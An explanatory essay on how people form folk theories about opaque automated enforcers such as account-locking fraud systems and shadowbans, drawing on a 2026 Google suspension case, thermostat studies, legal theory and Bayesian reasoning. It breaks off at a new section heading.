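# How people form folk models of opaque automated enforcers

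## Opaque automated enforcers and the folk models people form of them

Automated systems now make many decisions that moderators, managers or officials used to make. They remove posts, lock accounts, screen out job applicants and pick benefit claimants for investigation, usually without showing the people affected which rule they applied. To decide what to do next, those people work out their own accounts of what the system reacts to and compare notes with others. Social scientists call these accounts folk theories or folk models. People change their behavior based on them, whether they are accurate or badly wrong.

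### The Google suspension of November 2026

On 28 November 2026 the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot on X showing that Google had disabled one of his secondary accounts. Dunnagan said he could not use the models in Antigravity, Google's app for writing software with AI agents, until he passed an identity check, and that the ban arrived while he was trying to pass it (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). In the notice on the screen, Google alleged that someone had created or used the account together with multiple others to break its policies, possibly using a bot (Copes, 2026, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*). Google would consider the account for deletion from 24 October 2027.

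Dunnagan guessed that his use of Antigravity was to blame, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Millions of people saw the post, and many developers took it as proof that subscribing to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, could make them lose their entire Google account, including their email, photos and password resets for their other accounts. Steve Ruiz, founder of the software company Tldraw, wrote that he was "actually terrified" of using his subscription. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered a Google model again. Others advised opening a throwaway account before trying one.

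A second complaint added to the alarm. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone, cutting off his income from advertising and YouTube. He did not report losing his whole Google account, but Sharma points out that this distinction disappeared as the post spread.

Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day, and he then posted that Antigravity had not caused the ban. Activating a gifted trial on an account he had left idle had triggered automated fraud signals. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google, confirmed this. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and a false positive (a penalty on someone who did not break the rule). It said the suspension came from systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts, and denied any connection with AI use.

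The notice, Mohan's explanation and the company's statement can be reconciled. An idle account that suddenly starts a free trial might well look like one taken over by a thief or bot operator. But nobody outside Google can check this. Dunnagan knew that the account had been idle and that he had started a trial, but he could not see which signals the system had used, or whether the Antigravity identity check was among them. His confirmation therefore adds little to Google's explanation. TechSpot reports that users on X suspected they were hearing only part of the story.

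Google's denial also covered only whether using its AI products had caused the lock, while developers wanted to know whether it was safe to try them. According to Mohan, activating a trial was part of the cause, but Mohan did not specify in the post what the trial was for. If it was for an AI plan, signing up did contribute to the lock, even though Dunnagan's use of the product did not.

### Why the developers' inference was reasonable

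Google had penalized Antigravity users before. In February 2026 it cut off developers who had connected their Antigravity logins to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, so it could use Gemini models through their subscriptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the first wave of complaints to about 12 to 14 February. The users, some of whom were paying $250 a month, got no warning, only a notice that they had violated the terms of service. Mohan said that "malicious usage" had degraded the service for everyone else, but he conceded in a post quoted by VentureBeat that some of these users had not known they were breaking the terms. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that developers replied that the terms did not explicitly forbid what they had done. On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring everyone's access, and it updated its FAQ to name OpenClaw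 and two other tools as prohibited.

It is still unclear how far the February penalties reached. Google maintained that it had cut off only Antigravity, but several users said they had lost their whole Google accounts. PiunikaWeb describes an email one of them posted, in which Google said it had disabled the account for a policy violation but gave no exact reason. VentureBeat reported both the users' claim and Google's denial, but its closing advice to businesses treated the loss of whole accounts as a fact. By 28 February, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, replying to RyanShook's post *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* (2026), was calling it "way too risky" to use such services from one's primary account.

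The terms did not rule it out. Until 1 December 2026, they allowed for suspension of a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is a command-line tool for the same models). Sharma (2026) notes in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that this left developers unsure whether a violation could reach further. Developers therefore had a known precedent, disputed reports of something worse, ambiguous terms, and now a lock that happened during an Antigravity identity check. A notice about bots was unlikely to reassure people who run automated agents for a living. The stakes were also higher than with a rival's coding tool, where a banned user loses only the tool. A developer who thought the link to Gemini fairly unlikely could still sensibly keep it away from a main account.

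In the terms of 1 December, Google limits the penalty for violations to Antigravity access and promises a way to appeal. The terms do not cover the mechanism Google blamed for Dunnagan's lock, which did not depend on a violation of Antigravity's terms.

### What an enforcer is, and what can stay hidden

The system that locked Dunnagan's account is an automated enforcer, meaning a system that detects supposed rule-breaking or unfitness and imposes or triggers a consequence with little or no human decision in the individual case. People may well have chosen the criterion the system applies. The definition includes software that only flags a claimant for a human investigator, as well as hiring tools, which turn away applicants who have broken no rule. It excludes film recommenders because they do not treat anyone as at fault or unfit.

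People facing an opaque automated enforcer may not know its policy, the rule it actually applies, the reason for its decision in their own case, or that anything happened at all. They can learn one of these without learning the others.

The policy may be secret, or too vague to follow. After Google had named three forbidden tools, a user asked in the thread *WARNING* on its developer forum whether paid editor extensions broke the terms, and whether free ones did. The user reported working every day "in literal fear of being banned" because they didn't know what the rules were. The published rule is the text addressed to the people governed, here the terms and the FAQ.

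Even when a published rule is clear, people may not know the applied rule, meaning what the system actually does with a case, including its thresholds and errors. In February, Mohan explained that Google had blocked accounts where most of the activity came from outside the Antigravity product, in many cases over 90 percent of it. Users learned about that proportion from a post on X after the bans, but they did not learn whether there was an exact cut-off or where it lay.

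Users may also not know why an enforcer acted in their own case. In the forum post *My account has been suspended, and I don't understand why*, a user who had never installed OpenClaw could only list possible causes, namely an extension for checking the usage quota and four family accounts logged in to the same app. Someone in this position may understand the policy and still appeal on a wrong theory, defending conduct that nobody had questioned. Google's staff could supply a reason when they looked. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another user posted a reply from Google support that named OpenClaw as the cause after an internal investigation.

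Finally, people may not know that anything has happened to them. A shadowban reduces a user's visibility without notice. The user's posts stay up but draw fewer replies, as dull posts also do, so users need some ingenuity to test whether they have been shadowbanned.

An automated enforcer is opaque to people who cannot see the rule it applied, the reason for its decision, or that it made a decision at all. A missing or unreadable policy makes it more opaque. Opacity depends on the person as well as the system, so the same account lock can be opaque to the account holder but clear to an engineer with access to the logs.

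### What counts as a folk model

A folk model is a non-expert's working explanation of what a system reacts to, how, and why. People build it from experience and hearsay and use it to predict what the system will do. In many studies, this is called a "folk theory." One example is "If you use Gemini on your main account, Google may disable the whole account." It includes a trigger and a consequence, and people can act on it by using another account.

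"Non-expert" refers to the evidence a person has about this particular system. The developers who feared for their accounts know far more about software than most people do, but they were relying on screenshots and anecdotes to understand Google's fraud detection. An expert trying to reverse engineer it would set up comparable accounts, vary one thing at a time (an idle period, a trial, an Antigravity login), record which ones Google locked, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. The conclusion might match the folk model, but there would be much better evidence for it.

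A conspiracy theory adds hidden, coordinated intent to a folk model, and its holders tend to count denials as further evidence. Folk models don't require such intent. Most of the developers in November could have believed that a clumsy filter was lumping Gemini users together with abusers, and Google's denial could have changed their minds. Doubting the denial does not make someone a conspiracy theorist, since the company has not shown its evidence. The boundary is blurry in practice because people can easily add "they are doing this to us on purpose" to almost any folk model.

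Distrust alone has too little content to be a folk model. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, wrote that Google could ban his account "in a whim", without warning or due process. This judges Google's character and procedures but doesn't identify which conduct is dangerous, so no particular account lock, or absence of one, could count against it. Distrust does, however, affect which stories people are ready to believe.

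### A wrong model that works: the home thermostat

The idea of a folk theory predates the systems discussed here. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied how Americans understood their thermostats and defined folk theory much as above. Such a theory is "folk" because a social group shares it and people acquire it from everyday experience or from one another. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior. Kempton contrasted folk theories with the institutionalized theories that specialists take from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

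He found two theories in his interviews. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal or a tap, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat per minute. Engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory as wrong.

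The valve theory was nonetheless common. Of the 12 Michigan residents Kempton interviewed in depth, two held it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of residents of 38 houses, 62 percent thought that turning the thermostat up full would bring a cold house to the desired temperature sooner. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24 to 46 percent would have turned the dial past their target to heat a house faster, depending on what the researchers had asked them just before. Kempton estimated from these small samples that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

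The valve theory also served them fairly well. It implies that people should turn the heat up when it is colder outside. A working thermostat should make this unnecessary, but in many houses drafts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold in cold weather, and turning up the dial helps. The theory also implies that higher settings burn more fuel, which is true, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. It therefore favors turning the heat down at night. The husband of one of Kempton's informants, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever the night had saved. But the valve theory also leads people to adjust the dial constantly, and it wastes fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

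Kempton may give the valve theory slightly too much credit. Someone who holds the feedback theory can also turn up the dial when they still feel cold, and a believer in valves could make the husband's mistake about reheating. His evidence that the theories drive behavior is also indirect. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey townhouses showed one household changing the setting around waking, meals and bedtime, and another changing it nearly every waking hour. Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed these families, and he acknowledged that a household disagreement over the temperature could produce the same pattern. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, examined a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, so whatever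 theory those residents held had little effect on their behavior.

Despite these doubts, enough remains to support the definition of a folk model as one that can be false about the mechanism and still useful for its holder's purposes. In Kempton's interviews, the clearest valve theorist, a well-educated man he calls Bill, described himself as ignorant about thermostats and then set out a complete theory with operating rules. Researchers who ask people whether they understand an algorithm could therefore miss their folk models entirely.

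The November advice to use a throwaway account resembles the valve theory. If Google told the truth, the advice rested on a mistaken cause, since Gemini use did not bring on the lock. Yet keeping experiments away from one's main email limits the damage from a false positive of any origin, provided that a lock on one account does not spread to the other. However, Dunnagan's account was a secondary one with a trial on it, and the notice alleged that it was one of several. People who open spare accounts to try Gemini may be producing the sort of pattern that triggered the lock.

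It is also much easier to learn how a thermostat works than how an automated enforcer does. The room gets warmer or it doesn't, within the hour, and a mistake wastes only a little fuel. Anyone can take the cover off and look inside. Account locks are rare and have serious consequences, and the operator can change the applied rule overnight without telling anybody. A wrong theory of heating that has survived years of daily use has passed at least a rough practical test, which most theories of account bans have not.

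### Two kinds of rule

The gap between published and applied rules has a counterpart in legal philosophy. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law telling people not to steal and a law telling judges to hang convicted thieves are two distinct laws. Dan-Cohen calls rules for the general public "conduct rules" and rules for the officials who judge the public "decision rules". Bentham thought the law for judges necessarily implied the law for the public. Dan-Cohen argues instead that whether the two should match is a question of policy, and that there are sometimes reasons for them to differ.

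Dan-Cohen's thought experiment puts the public in one soundproof room and officials in another, a condition he calls acoustic separation. Lawmakers send a separate message to each room. If someone commits a crime under threat and pleads duress, lawmakers would want judges to be fair and excuse people who gave way to pressure that the judges themselves might not have withstood. But they would want the public to hear a flat prohibition, because it deters crime. Soundproof walls would let them do both, whereas a public that overhears the excuse would take the prohibition less seriously. Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial acoustic separation, since some legal messages are more likely to register with officials than with everyone else. He adds that describing the practice does not amount to endorsing it.

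Published rules correspond fairly well to conduct rules, and applied rules to decision rules. Google addressed its terms to developers, but used its working criterion about the share of outside traffic only to decide which accounts to block. Operators also have a reason to keep applied rules secret, similar to the lawmakers' reason in the duress case. A company that published the signals it uses to detect hijacking would be teaching hijackers how to avoid detection.

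But the separation between the rooms is imperfect, because penalties carry information about the decision rules. Dan-Cohen wonders in a footnote whether people in the public's room could guess those rules from patterns of outcomes, though he did not consider the point very important for his purposes. With automated enforcers, this kind of guessing is normal. People who are penalized post screenshots and compare notes, and they build a folk model from the results.

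A decision rule also differs from an applied rule because it is an instruction, which an official can follow or get wrong. An applied rule is whatever the system does, including its mistakes. Google's instruction may have been to lock hijacked accounts, but the system also locked one whose owner had neglected it. The people affected see only the lock, so they cannot distinguish the operator's intention from the system's errors and can mistake a false positive for a policy. According to Google, this happened in November.

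The duress example also differs from account bans because its hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, and as Dan-Cohen remarks, hardly anyone complains of escaping a punishment they expected. A hidden rule that is harsher than the published one, or that is applied wrongly, gives people a real grievance and a strong reason to work out what it is.

### Feeds, employers and the state

Research on folk models of algorithms grew quickly around 2015 with studies of social media feeds, whose users wondered why some posts appeared and others did not. A feed is an enforcer only when it demotes a post as a penalty, but the methods and much of the vocabulary come from those studies. The same questions arise in areas with higher stakes. Hiring tools score applicants before a recruiter reads their applications. Work platforms assign jobs to drivers and couriers and can deactivate their accounts.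 Tax authorities use software to choose whom to audit, and welfare agencies use it to score claimants for risk of fraud. People get very different amounts of evidence about how these systems work. A courier sees how the app responds every shift, whereas a taxpayer may face one audit in a lifetime and have nothing to compare it with.

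## How a person infers a hidden rule from its penalties

To infer a hidden rule from its penalties, a person has to notice a loss, decide whether it was a penalty, pick the act that caused it, and generalize from that act to a rule. Many people also guess why the operator would want such a rule. An error at an early step affects the later ones. Someone who mistakes an ordinary week of low views for a shadowban will go on to find a cause, a rule and a motive for a penalty that never happened.

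### Noticing a loss and calling it a penalty

A user who suspects a shadowban usually has little to go by except likes, views and follower counts. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced content moderation about how they thought it worked and what they had done to seek redress. West used "moderation" to mean that a platform had taken down a post or suspended an account. But West told Rekdal (2022), for *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, that some respondents also counted an unexplained loss of followers, or a post on a particular topic that got hardly any likes, as an attempt to shut them down. These respondents had already decided that the loss was a penalty, and a survey of users alone cannot check whether they were right.

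Their suspicion had some basis. YouTube and Facebook acknowledge reducing the reach of what they call borderline content, as Gillespie (2022) notes in *Do Not Recommend*. Rekdal reports that Facebook does not tell publishers whether or why it has demoted their pages because it fears they would use the details to find workarounds.

### Why the prior largely decides the conclusion

Suppose a user's latest post reaches half as many people as usual, and that such a drop occurs 90 percent of the time when there is a penalty and 20 percent of the time when there isn't. To work out the probability of a penalty, the user also needs a prior, which is how likely they thought a penalty was before they saw the drop. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' rule gives the probability after the drop (the posterior) as 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

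A user with a prior of 2 percent expects 20 of 1,000 posts to draw a penalty, and 18 of those to show the drop. They expect 196 of the other 980 to show it too. Penalties therefore account for 18 of the 214 expected drops, or about 8 percent. A user with a prior of 30 percent expects 270 drops from penalties and 140 from other causes, so penalties account for about 66 percent.

Both users saw the same drop and neither made a mistake, yet one should think a penalty unlikely and the other should think it probable. The drop multiplies everyone's odds of a penalty by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). This is a modest increase, so a person's conclusion depends mostly on their prior. Anyone with a prior above about 18 percent will conclude that a penalty is more likely than not.

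If drops were independent of each other, three in a row would take the first user from 2 percent to about 65 percent. But consecutive drops often have a common cause, such as an audience that is losing interest, so the second and third add little evidence. Professional auditors can also mistake related observations for independent ones, as Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) show in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*.

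Users also have to guess how often reach halves for no particular reason, and they see only their own numbers. Someone who thinks it happens 2 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent, will go from a prior of 2 percent to a posterior of 48 percent. They will have many opportunities to make this mistake, because at the true rate a person who posts ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one innocent drop, again assuming independence.

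*The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) compares Reddit users' suspicions that they were shadowbanned with whether they actually were. A Reddit shadowban hides everything a user writes from everyone else. The forum r/ShadowBan lets shadowbanned users' posts through, and a bot replies to tell posters whether they are banned. Over about a decade, 52,539 users posted there 94,173 times, and only 3.4 percent of those posts came from shadowbanned users. Suchow and colleagues count the rest as false suspicions, which is a little harsh because Reddit also hides individual posts without notice, and a user who had spotted one of those was right that something was wrong. Still, if users who suspect a shadowban are more likely than others to be under one, the rate of full shadowbans among ordinary users was presumably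 below 3.4 percent, so a prior of 30 percent would have been far too high.

Suchow and colleagues also point out that an operator could shift users' priors by announcing that it does or doesn't use shadowbans, without changing how it moderates. This works only on people who believe the operator. Twitter wrote on its help page, "we don't shadow ban! Ever", according to Rekdal, while it ranked posts lower if they came from people it considered bad-faith actors. A user who regards such ranking as a shadowban has no reason to lower their prior after reading Twitter's denial.

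### Picking the act and guessing the rule

Even someone who is sure they were penalized has to connect the penalty to something they did. Timing is the most readily available clue. Dunnagan blamed Antigravity for his account lock, which arrived during Antigravity's identity check. Rekdal quotes a TikTok user whose videos fell from thousands of views, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to barely 1,000 just after a run of posts about Black Lives Matter protests. TikTok may have penalized the protest videos, or viewers who had come for them may not have cared for the user's normal content, which the user had just gone back to posting. Timing is even less reliable when penalties are delayed. If a system acts only after enough complaints accumulate, the user's most recent post may have had nothing to do with the penalty.

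Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 marginalized social media users about removals they disagreed with (*Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, 2023). One was a Black woman whose Instagram post about Black Lives Matter had attracted hostile comments before Instagram removed it. The notice did not name the rule she had broken. She eventually concluded that Instagram automatically removes any post that receives enough reports, so hostile users can take down whatever they like. This is plausible, but she would have seen the same evidence if a filter had reacted to her wording or a moderator had made a mistake.

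A removed post usually has many features that could have triggered the removal. Suppose it contains five words that its author considers risky. If the filter reacts to a single word, there are five candidates. If it can also react to combinations, any one or more of the five words could be responsible, which makes 31 candidates (2⁵ − 1). The platform would remove the post under any of these rules, so the removal gives the author no reason to favor one over another. The picture, the account's history or a plain error could also explain the removal.

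The author could find out more by posting each of the five words separately. If one word is the trigger, one post will disappear. But if the filter reacts only to a combination, all five posts will stay up, and the author may wrongly decide that none of the words matter. Each test also risks another penalty, and if the platform is stricter with repeat offenders, the tests change how it treats the account. Even a correct conclusion may not last, because platforms keep changing. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) argues that users therefore have to re-evaluate their theories constantly.

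An author who suspects five words in a removed post is safer dropping all of them. The next post then stays up, which feels like confirmation, but it would have stayed up under every theory, including that the first removal was a mistake. At least four of the words may be harmless, and the author will never learn which. Someone who wrongly thinks a word is safe will keep using it and eventually be penalized, but nothing corrects the belief that a harmless word is dangerous, because the person avoids it. Mayworm and colleagues interviewed a man whose photos of his transition-related surgery were removed by Facebook's nudity filter, although Facebook's published rule allowed them. He stopped posting such photos, so he has no way to notice if Facebook has since fixed the filter.

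People also lack a record of acts that went unpunished, because users complain about penalties but hardly anyone reports that a post went through normally. To learn whether a word affects removal, a person needs to know how often posts with the word are removed and how often similar posts without it are. Twenty screenshots of removed posts containing the word are weak evidence if 20,000 others containing it stayed up.

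### Guessing the motive

A Latina user in the same interviews had posted a photo of herself in a bathing suit, which Instagram removed, citing its community guidelines. Yet she kept seeing swimwear advertisements whose models wore less. She concluded that Instagram treats images as lewd when they make no money for a company. She had better evidence than most people have, because she could compare her photo with similar images that Instagram allowed. But Instagram may check advertisements by a separate process, and she could see only the ones it had accepted.

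A person can infer as little about motive from a single removal as from Dunnagan's lock, and some interviewees allowed for this. One whose topless selfie had been removed thought Instagram's nudity policy discriminated against transgender people because of who had written it, but did not think the writers necessarily meant harm.

Comparing many cases can rule out some explanations. When Twitter attributed apparent shadowbans to a bug, *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), by Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, turned the claim into a testable hypothesis. A random bug should affect users evenly across the network. The rival hypothesis was that shadowbans cluster, like an infection, among users who interact with each other. A user looking at one account cannot tell which hypothesis is right. Even clusters would not reveal a motive, because a filter aimed at rings of spammers would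 also produce them.

### Where priors come from

Mayworm and colleagues trace many of these judgments to "platform spirit", DeVito's term for what a user thinks a platform is for and is supposed to do. Users form this impression from the platform's public statements, features and conduct. All 24 interviewees thought platforms were biased against marginalized users in some way. DeVito had earlier found that folk theories can worsen people's view of a platform. Mayworm and colleagues found that this view also influences folk theories, as people who already thought poorly of a platform drew on that opinion to explain the next removal.

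A person should use what they concluded from one removal as their prior, in Bayesian terms, when they interpret the next. But they make a mistake if they count the same removal twice, first as proof that the platform is hostile and then, because the platform is hostile, as an obvious case of targeting. Interviews after the fact can't show how often this happens. Mayworm and colleagues also recruited only people who disagreed with a removal, 21 in the United States and three in India.

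People also build new theories out of old ones. One TikTok user believed that the platform removes more videos from small accounts, and separately that large accounts mostly belong to white people. From these beliefs, the user concluded that TikTok favors white creators. That may be true, but such conclusions are less certain than they feel. A person who is 70 percent sure of each of two unrelated premises should be only 49 percent sure that both hold.

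In 2018 DeVito and four co-authors published interviews with 28 people about how they understood social media feeds and how this affected the way they presented themselves. The interviewees drew on outside sources as well as what they saw on the platform, and most of their theories combined several sources or inferences. Mayworm and colleagues give articles and discussions about moderation as examples of outside sources. Two users with identical accounts and losses can therefore start with very different assumptions if only one has read about suppression. However, the interviews were about feeds in general, and 28 are too few to establish how much weight people give to each source when they suspect a penalty.

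Many of the people West surveyed thought that platforms were deliberately suppressing their views, while others suspected that hostile users were coordinating to report them. Some had no theory and only wanted to know what to do differently. Whom a person blames matters because it suggests a remedy. A person who blames a filter can reword their posts, but rewording will not help if hostile users report every post.

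Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, measured this link between blame and remedy in a case without penalties. In June 2026 the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu launched a World Cup channel, and users began to discuss an apparent influx of men. Zhou and Zhou collected 808 comments from eight busy threads and coded the 262 relevant ones for whom or what they blamed and what response they described. Only 70 contained both. Of these, comments that blamed the algorithm mostly described technical measures such as filtering content, while those that blamed other users more often described confronting, reporting or educating them. The association was strong (Cramér's V = 0.583, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect).

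This does not show that the explanation came first. One commenter had clicked "not interested" at least fifty times and was still getting World Cup videos. Someone in that position may well blame the algorithm because clicking did not work. Zhou and Zhou also chose the threads for their popularity and do not treat them as representative of the platform.

### How people diagnose a shadowban

A 2022 survey by Nicholas for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, covered 1,205 American social media users, of whom 274 believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. CDT set a quota for such people, so they make up a larger share of the sample than of the population, where they are nearly one in ten according to Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*. When asked what had first made them realize or suspect it, 44 percent chose a drop in engagement, as Ibrahim and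 Girmay report, and 42 percent had found that their profile or posts did not appear when they looked from another account. Respondents could choose two answers (CDT, 2022), so some may have given both. The two-point gap is not meaningful with so few respondents.

Engagement can drop because the platform reduced a post's reach or because the audience didn't care for the post. The drop alone cannot show which happened, and as the Bayesian example suggests, it should change most people's beliefs about the cause only a little.

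Checking from a second account can provide much better evidence, depending on the kind of shadowban. On Reddit, where a ban hides everything, looking at one's own profile from a private browser window is nearly conclusive. Other platforms may only leave a post out of search results, hashtag pages or recommendations, so being able to open it from a direct link proves little. A friend's account is a poor choice for the test because, according to Rekdal, Facebook can keep a blocked post visible to the user's direct connections. Failing to find the post in somebody's feed also proves little, because feeds differ from person to person. It would be stronger evidence if the post were missing from a search on several unconnected accounts while similar posts by other people appeared. Groups sometimes organize such tests, which the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* calls "collaborative algorithm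 investigation".

The 42 percent figure also doesn't measure how often checking from a second account reveals a problem, because the survey asked this question only of people who still believed they were shadowbanned. It would have excluded anyone who had checked from another account, found their posts and stopped worrying.

Suchow and colleagues got quite different figures when they messaged 500 Reddit users who had just posted on r/ShadowBan and asked why they suspected a shadowban. Only 16 percent mentioned low engagement, the most common answer, and 2.7 percent had found their profile invisible to a friend or in a private window. CDT's respondents picked from a short list, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Reddit users who have already seen that their profile is invisible also have less need to post on r/ShadowBan, where a bot checks for bans.

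One of Mayworm's interviewees suspected that Facebook was suppressing their political posts on transgender issues, so they tested this by asking their Facebook friends to like the posts. Few did, and the interviewee "vaguely attributed" this to suppression, although the result would have been the same if friends had seen the request and ignored it.

### Biased pattern-seeking or sensible inference

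Some of this evidence suggests that people see patterns in noise. Stephen Barnard, who studies media and technology, told Rekdal that people who distrust the platforms take every post that fails to catch on as further evidence of suppression. Suchow and colleagues found users who blamed shadowbans for glitches that no shadowban could cause. On this view, folk models of penalties come from ordinary biases, such as remembering the posts that flopped, reading intent into chance and not looking for counterexamples.

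Mayworm and colleagues defend the theorists, describing their theories as products of real experience with moderation, and with discrimination elsewhere, among users who cannot see the system directly. This seems right, since the platforms do demote posts without telling anyone, and a person who has seen wrongful removals has grounds for a higher prior. But Mayworm and colleagues also argue that the theories' accuracy matters less than their existence, because a theory that is common in a community indicates that the platform probably harms that community disproportionately. That goes too far, since a shared prior could make a theory common even where the platform treats everyone alike, and a person deciding which words to avoid needs an accurate theory.

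The low hit rate on Reddit does not decide between these views. A user who puts the chance of a shadowban at 8 percent, and can easily check, is right to check and will usually find nothing. Good reasoners could therefore produce thousands of false suspicions. How confident they were, and whether they accepted the answer, matters more. Researchers could follow r/ShadowBan users after the bot has cleared them and see who drops the belief. Users in the study posted there an average of 1.8 times each, perhaps because they refused to believe the bot or because they had new reasons to worry.

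Researchers could test the reasoning more directly with a mock platform. They could tell participants how often it penalizes posts, show them how much views normally vary, and then ask how likely a penalty is after a drop in views. Sensible reasoners would be more suspicious when penalties are common and less suspicious when views vary widely, while people who were merely seeing patterns would be about equally suspicious regardless of either factor.

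Such an experiment would not show whether people's prior beliefs about real platforms are reasonable, because a person can update perfectly from an absurd belief. In Nicholas's survey, people who believed they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender, and the causes they named most often were their political views (39 percent) and their positions on social issues (29 percent). Platforms may penalize these groups more, or people in these groups may be more likely to expect a penalty. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often each platform demotes each group's posts, and how often it does so by mistake. Suzor, West and colleagues argue that calls for transparency should focus on access to large-scale data of this sort.

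## How beliefs about hidden rules spread

Few people are penalized often enough to work out a rule from their own cases, so most get their folk models at least partly from others. They hear practical advice, stories that circulate despite official denials, and cautionary tales about people who went too far.

### Gossip, folklore and control parables

For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online for three years and interviewed ten vloggers. Bishop uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean theories and strategies about recommendation algorithms that people work out together and share to stay visible and keep earning. In one Twitter exchange, a vlogger worried that she was putting quantity above quality. Another reassured her that, according to "the YouTube playbook", "the algorithm rewards you for uploading 15 min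 of content a week". Both women's followers could read the exchange. The tip is easy to follow but hard to verify, since a vlogger would probably get more views in weeks when she uploaded more simply because there was more to watch.

YouTube's recommendations are not an enforcer, but people share tips about avoiding penalties in much the same way.

Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, uses "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that can conflict with official accounts. Folklore doesn't have to be useful. It lasts partly because, as Ibrahim and Girmay put it, users cannot readily disprove it. In the University of Helsinki's *Who is visible on social media?* (2024), Savolainen says that platforms such as TikTok have "no single algorithm", only many layers of models that keep learning. A claim that "the algorithm"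 hates a topic is therefore too vague for a user to test.

Folklore about hidden rules can be right. Pole dancers had long suspected that Instagram was hiding their posts, and in 2019 Instagram apologized to them for mistakenly demoting pole-dancing hashtags, as Are (2026) recounts in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*.

In China, imprisonment, violence and administrative punishment reach far fewer than 1 percent of journalists and lawyers. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) introduced the idea of control parables to help explain why the rest comply. Control parables are stories that journalists and lawyers tell each other about people who overstepped. They draw lessons from these stories about which actions are dangerous and why, but the lessons are speculative because nobody has told them exactly where the limit lies.

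A control parable can restrain people even when the operator doesn't want it to. The story of the Google suspension in November 2026 led some developers to keep their main accounts away from Google's AI tools, although Google wanted developers to use those tools. The Chinese state, by contrast, may benefit when frightened journalists avoid more than they need to.

The same belief can spread as advice ("Don't use that word") or as a parable ("My friend used that word and lost her account"). People who hear only the advice might try the word once to see what happens, but the parable discourages this by describing a consequence.

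### Testing theories together

Delmonaco, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) surveyed and interviewed social media users of different races, genders and sexual orientations about shadowbans. According to the University of Michigan, some of them tested each other's suspicions and shared the results. Groups like these can gather more evidence than any one member because they can check an account from several others and compare losses. But they can also overrate that evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay cite the study as finding that users treated a difference in view counts between two comparable posts as definitive proof, although such differences also arise by chance.

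A group can make chance look even more like a pattern. One of Bishop's interviewees said that when her views fell, she and other YouTubers would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" Suppose that in any given week 20 percent of vloggers have a bad week by chance, independently of each other. In a group of 20, someone having a bad week would find at least one other member having one about 99 percent of the time, so finding one is almost no evidence of a shared cause.

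She would learn more by asking everybody and counting. Four bad weeks out of 20 would be normal, while 15 would suggest a common cause, which could be a holiday or a change in ranking rather than a penalty. In 2018 the vlogger Carly Rowena did something like this when she polled her Instagram followers on whether her latest YouTube video had reached their subscription boxes. They could answer "Yes!" or "I didn't see it!", so the poll also counted people the video had reached.

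### Opposed activists with the same suspicion

After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, Riedl, Martin and Woolley (2023) interviewed 19 activists on both sides about how platforms treated their posts. *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* (Miller, 2024) summarizes the activists' theories. Many anti-abortion activists thought platforms supported abortion rights and punished them for disagreeing, and pointed to permanent bans, especially on TikTok. Activists for abortion rights often thought platforms obstructed their advertisements while letting their opponents advertise freely. Many also believed shadowbanning had worsened after the Court's decision leaked.

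Both camps thought platforms had censored them for their beliefs, a view Riedl and colleagues call "ideological suspicion". They also assumed that more visibility for one side meant less for the other.

The two accounts cannot both be true of the same platform, because it cannot favor each side over the other overall. Different platforms might lean in different directions. But a platform could also hurt both sides by demoting everything about abortion, or by rejecting many advertisements about it to avoid controversy. Activists would know about their own side's rejected advertisements and see the other side's accepted ones, but they would rarely hear about the other side's rejections. Each side could then conclude that the platform was against it in particular. The researchers did not try to establish what the platforms did, so the interviews cannot show whether this happened.

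### Why a false belief can outlive its evidence

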